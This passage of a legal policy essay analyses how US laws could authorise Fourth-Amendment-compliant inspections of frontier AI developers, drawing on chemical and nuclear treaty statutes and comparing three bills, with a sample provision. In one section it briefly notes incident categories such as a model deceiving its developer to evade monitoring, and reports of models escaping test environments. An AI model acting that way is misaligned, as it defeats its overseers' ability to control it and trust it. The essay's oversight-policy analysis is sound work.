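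Congress was vaguer about urgent visits. IAEA inspectors who are already at a nuclear site may ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice or less. In that case US officials may enter without consent or a warrant "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". Courts will probably never strike the clause down, because it permits only what the Constitution already allows, but it doesn't tell inspectors when they may enter. The power is easiest to defend at licensed reactors, which federal inspectors already enter routinely. An AI law with the same wording would leave officials and developers to argue about its meaning during an emergency.

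### What this implies for an AI treaty

If the United States signed a treaty allowing foreign inspectors into AI companies, the inspectors would still need the developer's consent or another ground that satisfies the Fourth Amendment. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the court-martial of Clarice Covert for killing her husband, an American airman, at a base in England. The government had defended the court-martial partly by citing an agreement with Britain. According to the lead opinion, no agreement with another country can free Congress or the president from constitutional limits.

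Treaty negotiators can allow for constitutional limits on searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments take account of those limits when they give access for a challenge inspection. An AI treaty that required entry within an hour would force the United States to break either the treaty or its own law, whereas a deadline of a day or two would give a judge time to consider a warrant application.

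The 2006 nuclear law is the better model for suspected cheating on an AI treaty. Under the 1998 Act, the government would have to show a judge probable cause that someone had violated it, and another country's suspicion alone might not be enough. Under the 2006 law, officials could get an administrative warrant by showing that a declaration was probably false. If an AI treaty required companies to declare large training runs, officials might be able to justify a visit with satellite images or power bills that didn't match a declaration, even if Congress had not made the training itself a crime.

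Congress also protected US secrets from foreign inspectors, sometimes in ways that weakened the treaty. No laboratory outside the United States may analyse samples taken at an American chemical plant, and the president may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security. The president can also object to individual chemical inspectors, and no court may review that decision. Federal law bars nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism from carrying out IAEA inspections in the United States. If a chemical inspection amounts to a taking of property, the company can seek compensation from the US government.

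AI companies would want all of these protections, and a rule that no copy of a model may leave the country would be an obvious equivalent of the rule on samples. But other governments could adopt the same veto as the president's and use it to block visits to their own developers. The United States could make reservations in the nuclear case because its participation was "completely voluntary", in the words of the U.S. Code. In an AI treaty, it would be one of the main countries that others wanted to inspect, because most frontier developers are American.

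### Which companies, buildings and computers

If a law applies only above a threshold of computing power or spending, developers can know in advance whether it covers them, and inspectors are kept out of the ordinary businesses that the Supreme Court protected in *Barlow's* and *Patel*. The threshold has to be drafted carefully. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, as received in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier developer by reference to "subsection (l)", but its definitions are numbered paragraphs with no such subsection, which a court would probably treat as a drafting error. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a company that learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power could stay outside the law.

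The law should cover the developer's offices and any data centre, owned or rented, where it trains or stores a covered model. It should also place duties, such as keeping an inventory of chips, directly on the data centre's operator. Otherwise, the operator could object that Congress regulated its customer's business and not its own.

Developers keep many records on servers far from their offices, and federal magistrate judges can generally authorise searches only within their own districts. Congress should let one judge approve a search of every record that staff can ordinarily reach from the inspected site. It did something similar in 2018, when it required communications companies to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. Without such a clause, a developer could argue that a warrant for its San Francisco office does not cover logs stored in Iowa.

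### Who comes, why and how often

The law should name the officials who may enter and expressly authorise contractors if the agency needs outside specialists, to avoid a dispute like the one over contractors at Stauffer Chemical's plants. Under the 1998 Act, an FBI agent accompanies the foreign inspectors on almost every visit, but staff from the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA may not take part, according to the U.S. Code. The agent can watch the inspectors, and the ban stops the two agencies from using the visit to look for unrelated violations.

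A domestic AI law should copy the ban but leave out the FBI agent. If an agent joined every visit, a developer could argue that the inspections were really a search for evidence of crime, which *Ferguson* would forbid without a criminal warrant. Inspections would be easier to defend in court if Congress tied each one to specific duties in the same law, such as securing model weights or reporting incidents. A stated purpose such as "to promote AI safety" would be too vague, because an inspector could use it to justify looking at almost anything.

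A law would need to specify how many routine visits are allowed and a neutral method of selection. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment whenever it considers one necessary to "monitor significant changes in risk", with no annual limit. Private auditors would do the work, but if a court treated them as government agents, the developer could object that officials had too much choice about when to search. Congress could tie extra visits to defined events. The bill already lists four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. "Loss of control" would need a definition, since companies already report models escaping from test environments.

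Most inspection laws limit visits to business hours, which works for a junkyard but not for a data centre staffed all night, so the law should state specific times. The Fourth Amendment does not require advance notice, but notice gives a company time to find the right engineers and supports the claim that a company that admitted inspectors did so freely.

### What inspectors may examine and ask

Congress should list the records that developers must keep and let inspectors see those records, the equipment they describe and little else. A judge could then use the list to specify in a warrant what inspectors may see. The 1998 and 2006 laws exclude financial, pricing, personnel, patent and research data unless the treaty requires access. An AI law should keep most of these exclusions but drop the one for research data, because it would cover training logs and safety tests and could let a developer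 withhold almost everything an inspector needs.

Private interviews are easier to defend if employees may decline. The workplace safety law lets OSHA inspectors question employees privately. In *INS v. Delgado* (1984), the Supreme Court held that immigration agents had not seized a factory's workforce by questioning workers during a raid. Other agents stood near the exits, but the Court reasoned that a reasonable worker would have felt free to refuse to answer. An AI law could also protect employees from dismissal for talking to an inspector, which would encourage candour more than any power to compel answers.

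Inspectors should read sensitive material on site and leave model weights where they are. The law should bar them from reading users' conversations unless the user consents or officials have the kind of warrant that the Stored Communications Act requires. Contractors may fall outside the Trade Secrets Act, so the law should also make them subject to the criminal penalties for leaking secrets. The 1998 Act set a maximum of five years in prison for officials who wilfully disclose protected business information, compared with one year under the general law.

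### Refusals, penalties and review

The law should distinguish between refusing a request to inspect and defying a warrant. A developer that refuses a request should face, at most, a warrant application. If it defies the warrant, a court can hold it in contempt and impose a penalty, and US marshals can enforce entry. The law should authorise force expressly, and only with a warrant, because after *Colonnade* a penalty for refusal does not imply a power to enter by force.

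Penalties should not build up while a company makes a reasonable challenge, but the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties for denying access would. The bill is more careful about emergency orders to suspend a model. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the department made a fresh finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, in which the department would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington, D.C. With few changes, Congress could use the same procedure for disputes over access.

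The law should also let a developer go to court after an inspection. A court can then correct a search that went beyond the warrant, though this does not replace the chance to object beforehand. If inspectors copied files the warrant did not cover, the judge should be able to order the agency to return them and not use them.

Anthropic's draft bill suggests that drafters can easily miss these points. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considered the bill's rules on auditors' access to information better than FRONTIER's but thought they still had "Fourth Amendment problems". Bullock did not list the problems, but an obvious candidate would be a duty to admit a private auditor before the developer has had a chance to object.

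### A sample provision

Congress could put these choices into a provision like this:

1. This section covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It also covers the operator of any data centre that the company uses to train or store such a model.
2. Only Commerce Department employees, and contractors whom the Secretary names in writing, may inspect.
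3. Inspectors may check only whether the company and the operator are obeying this Act's rules on securing model weights, testing models, keeping records and reporting incidents.
4. The department shall inspect each company twice a year, on dates and at sites that it draws at random. It may make one further visit within 30 days of a critical safety incident.
5. Inspectors shall come between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on a working day and give 24 hours' written notice. The department may omit notice if it records specific reasons to expect that someone will destroy evidence.
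6. Inspectors may examine chips, security systems and the records that this Act requires, including records that staff can reach from the site. They may not copy model weights, read users' conversations or open legally privileged files.
7. Inspectors may ask to speak to any employee in private. The employee may decline or bring a lawyer.
8. The company or operator may refuse entry for any reason, and refusal is not a violation. The department may then ask a federal magistrate judge for a warrant. It may apply without telling the company, and before any refusal if it has omitted notice under clause 5.
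9. From the time of the notice or the request to enter, the company and operator shall preserve the records described in clause 6.
10. Anyone who defies a warrant is liable for up to $1 million a day after a hearing. Penalties do not build up while a court considers a challenge made in good faith.
11. Within 30 days of an inspection, the company or operator may ask a federal court to review it and order the return of anything taken unlawfully.

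### The sample under the *Burger* test

The sample does not need the exception for closely regulated industries, because clause 8 lets a company insist on a warrant. To rely on the exception, Congress would have to replace that clause with a duty to admit inspectors without a warrant. A court would then ask whether AI development is closely regulated, which it probably is not at present, before applying the three criteria from *Burger*.

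The government could probably show a substantial interest in preventing the theft or misuse of dangerous models, especially if Congress had recorded detailed findings. Clauses 2 to 6 of the sample also serve most of the functions of a warrant, because they specify who will inspect and how often, and limit the hours, purpose and records covered. A judge might worry about the visits after an incident, since their scope depends on how broadly Congress defines "critical safety incident". The power to omit notice might also be a concern, because officials would exercise it without outside review.

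The warrantless version would probably fail on necessity. Clause 5 gives the company a day's notice, so the government could not argue that applying for a warrant would alert the company. Congress could remove the notice requirement, but would then have to explain why an unannounced visit with a warrant would not work just as well. A clause limited to surprise checks of easily erased logs would have the best chance of surviving a court challenge.

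### If AI is not closely regulated

If a court decided that AI development was not closely regulated, the warrantless version would fail, but the original sample should survive. Under the original sample, a developer that turned inspectors away on the day of a scheduled visit would break no rule. The department would take the result of the random draw to a magistrate judge, as OSHA would after a refusal, and the developer would face a penalty only if it then defied the judge's order. A company that challenged the law before any inspection would struggle to show that it had the same defect as the Los Angeles hotel ordinance, which was struck down for giving hotels no chance to object before being penalized, because clause 8 gives developers that chance.

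A developer could still challenge parts of the sample. It might call the duty to preserve records an unlawful seizure, but it would keep the records and could use them, which is less intrusive than guarding a hotel register, a step the Court accepted in *Patel*. After an incident, the department would need to connect its request to that incident. If a company reported stolen weights, a judge might approve a search of access logs but refuse a search of all that year's safety tests.

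The sample does not provide for a permanent evaluator. Two visits a year can't justify stationing one on site, and a warrant with start and finish dates would not support it either. Congress could offer a separate written agreement for each site, modelled on the facility agreements that can replace the standard procedures under the 1998 Act. The agreement could specify which systems the evaluator may use and how either side may end it. A developer that ended the agreement would return to ordinary inspections under the sample.

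### What the three bills specify

The FRONTIER column below follows the July text, which its sponsors have since revised. The SAFE AI and MONITOR columns follow Hashim and colleagues and the sponsors' announcements, which only outline the bills. "Not described" means the outlines do not cover the point, although the bill may.

| Drafting choice | FRONTIER Act (July text) | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
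|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Specified, by computing power, revenue and spending; regulation may raise the thresholds | Frontier developers; thresholds not described | Developers of advanced models; thresholds not described |
| Premises and remote systems | Access to "systems"; no power to enter premises, and rented data centres not mentioned | Inside companies; sites not described | Not described |
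| Who gets access | Private auditors; licensing details for IVOs left to regulation | Government evaluators | IVOs |
| Purpose | Specified: checking safeguards against catastrophic risk | Safety evaluations | Deciding whether to approve a release |
| Triggers and frequency | IVO report at least every six months; no limit on extra assessments | Evaluators on site; tests before internal use and release | Before release |
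| Notice and hours | "Timely access upon request"; no hours | Not described | Not described |
| Scope | Whatever is "reasonably necessary"; minimum assessment standards left to regulation | Not described | Not described |
| Interviews | Access to "personnel"; no rules for interviews | Not described | Not described |
| Secrets and user data | Security rules and exemption from public-records requests specified; secure processing left to regulation; user conversations not mentioned | Not described | Not described |
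| Refusal | Up to $1 million a day | Civil penalties for violations; treatment of refusal not described | Not described |
| Review before penalties | A court must impose the penalty, but it can build up in the meantime | "Due process" promised; details not described | Not described |
| Warrant after refusal | None | Not described | Not described |
| Court review afterwards | For emergency orders, but no separate review of access | Not described | Not described |

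The FRONTIER Act specifies in detail what auditors must report but leaves much of their conduct on site to regulation or to the developer's own security rules. The Commerce Department could fill some of these gaps, for instance by setting hours for visits, but only Congress can give the department a power of entry or authorize a judge to issue a warrant.

Poor drafting would do the most damage to the SAFE AI Act, because the bill would put government employees inside companies. Its sponsors have promised civil penalties and emergency powers "to stop dangerous models", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Neither would settle what an evaluator should do if a developer cancelled their security pass. The MONITOR Act may need less detail about entry if officials can decide from documents and remote tests. But a regulator that suspected a company of secretly training an unapproved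 model would still need a way to enter its premises.

### Surprise and speed against judicial control

Warrants delay an inspection, and a developer could use the time to alter its logs, though probably not to hide its chips. Congress could keep the warrant requirement and reduce this risk by requiring developers to send the Commerce Department a daily hash of their training and access logs. A log that was changed later would no longer match its hash. A developer could still delete the log, but the department could prove that it had existed.

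Hashes wouldn't reveal a training run that a developer never logged. Officials would need to surprise the company to find one, and a warrant can preserve surprise if they get it before they arrive. A judge can often decide quickly, as in Kansas, and federal judges can already issue criminal warrants by telephone or email. A warrant application for an AI developer would take longer because the judge would have to understand a list of technical records, but standard forms and a fixed list of records would speed up the review.

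When the department applies for a warrant in secret, the judge hears only from the government. If the department misdescribed an incident, the developer may not find out until inspectors have read its files. Court review afterwards helps, but inspectors will still know any training methods they saw. Sending every application to one court would let its judges develop expertise, although using the magistrate nearest the site would usually be faster. Congress could let the department apply to either, provided that it told the second judge about any earlier refusal.

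Judicial control matters more for AI than for most industries because there are few developers and they have political enemies. An administration that disliked one company could inspect it repeatedly and call each visit routine, but a judge who asked to see the random draw used to select companies would notice. Warrants also protect the agency from accusations of retaliation, which every visit to a company in dispute with the White House would otherwise attract.

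Congress might still want a power to make surprise visits to data centres without a warrant. If a court later struck down that power, evidence already gathered under it might still be usable in criminal cases. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), police had searched a Chicago wrecking yard under a state law allowing warrantless inspections, and a federal court struck down the law the next day. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence because the officer had reasonably relied on the law. But a developer could sue before any visit and ask a judge to block the power. A severability clause would keep the law's warrant procedure in force if the judge did so. Without that clause, the department might have no inspection programme until the appeals ended.

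Starting with warrants would also give Congress better evidence about whether inspectors need a warrantless power. Such a power would add little if developers routinely admit inspectors and judges issue warrants within hours. But if logs disappear while warrant applications are pending, the government will have the proof of necessity that Kansas lacked when it lost the kennel case.
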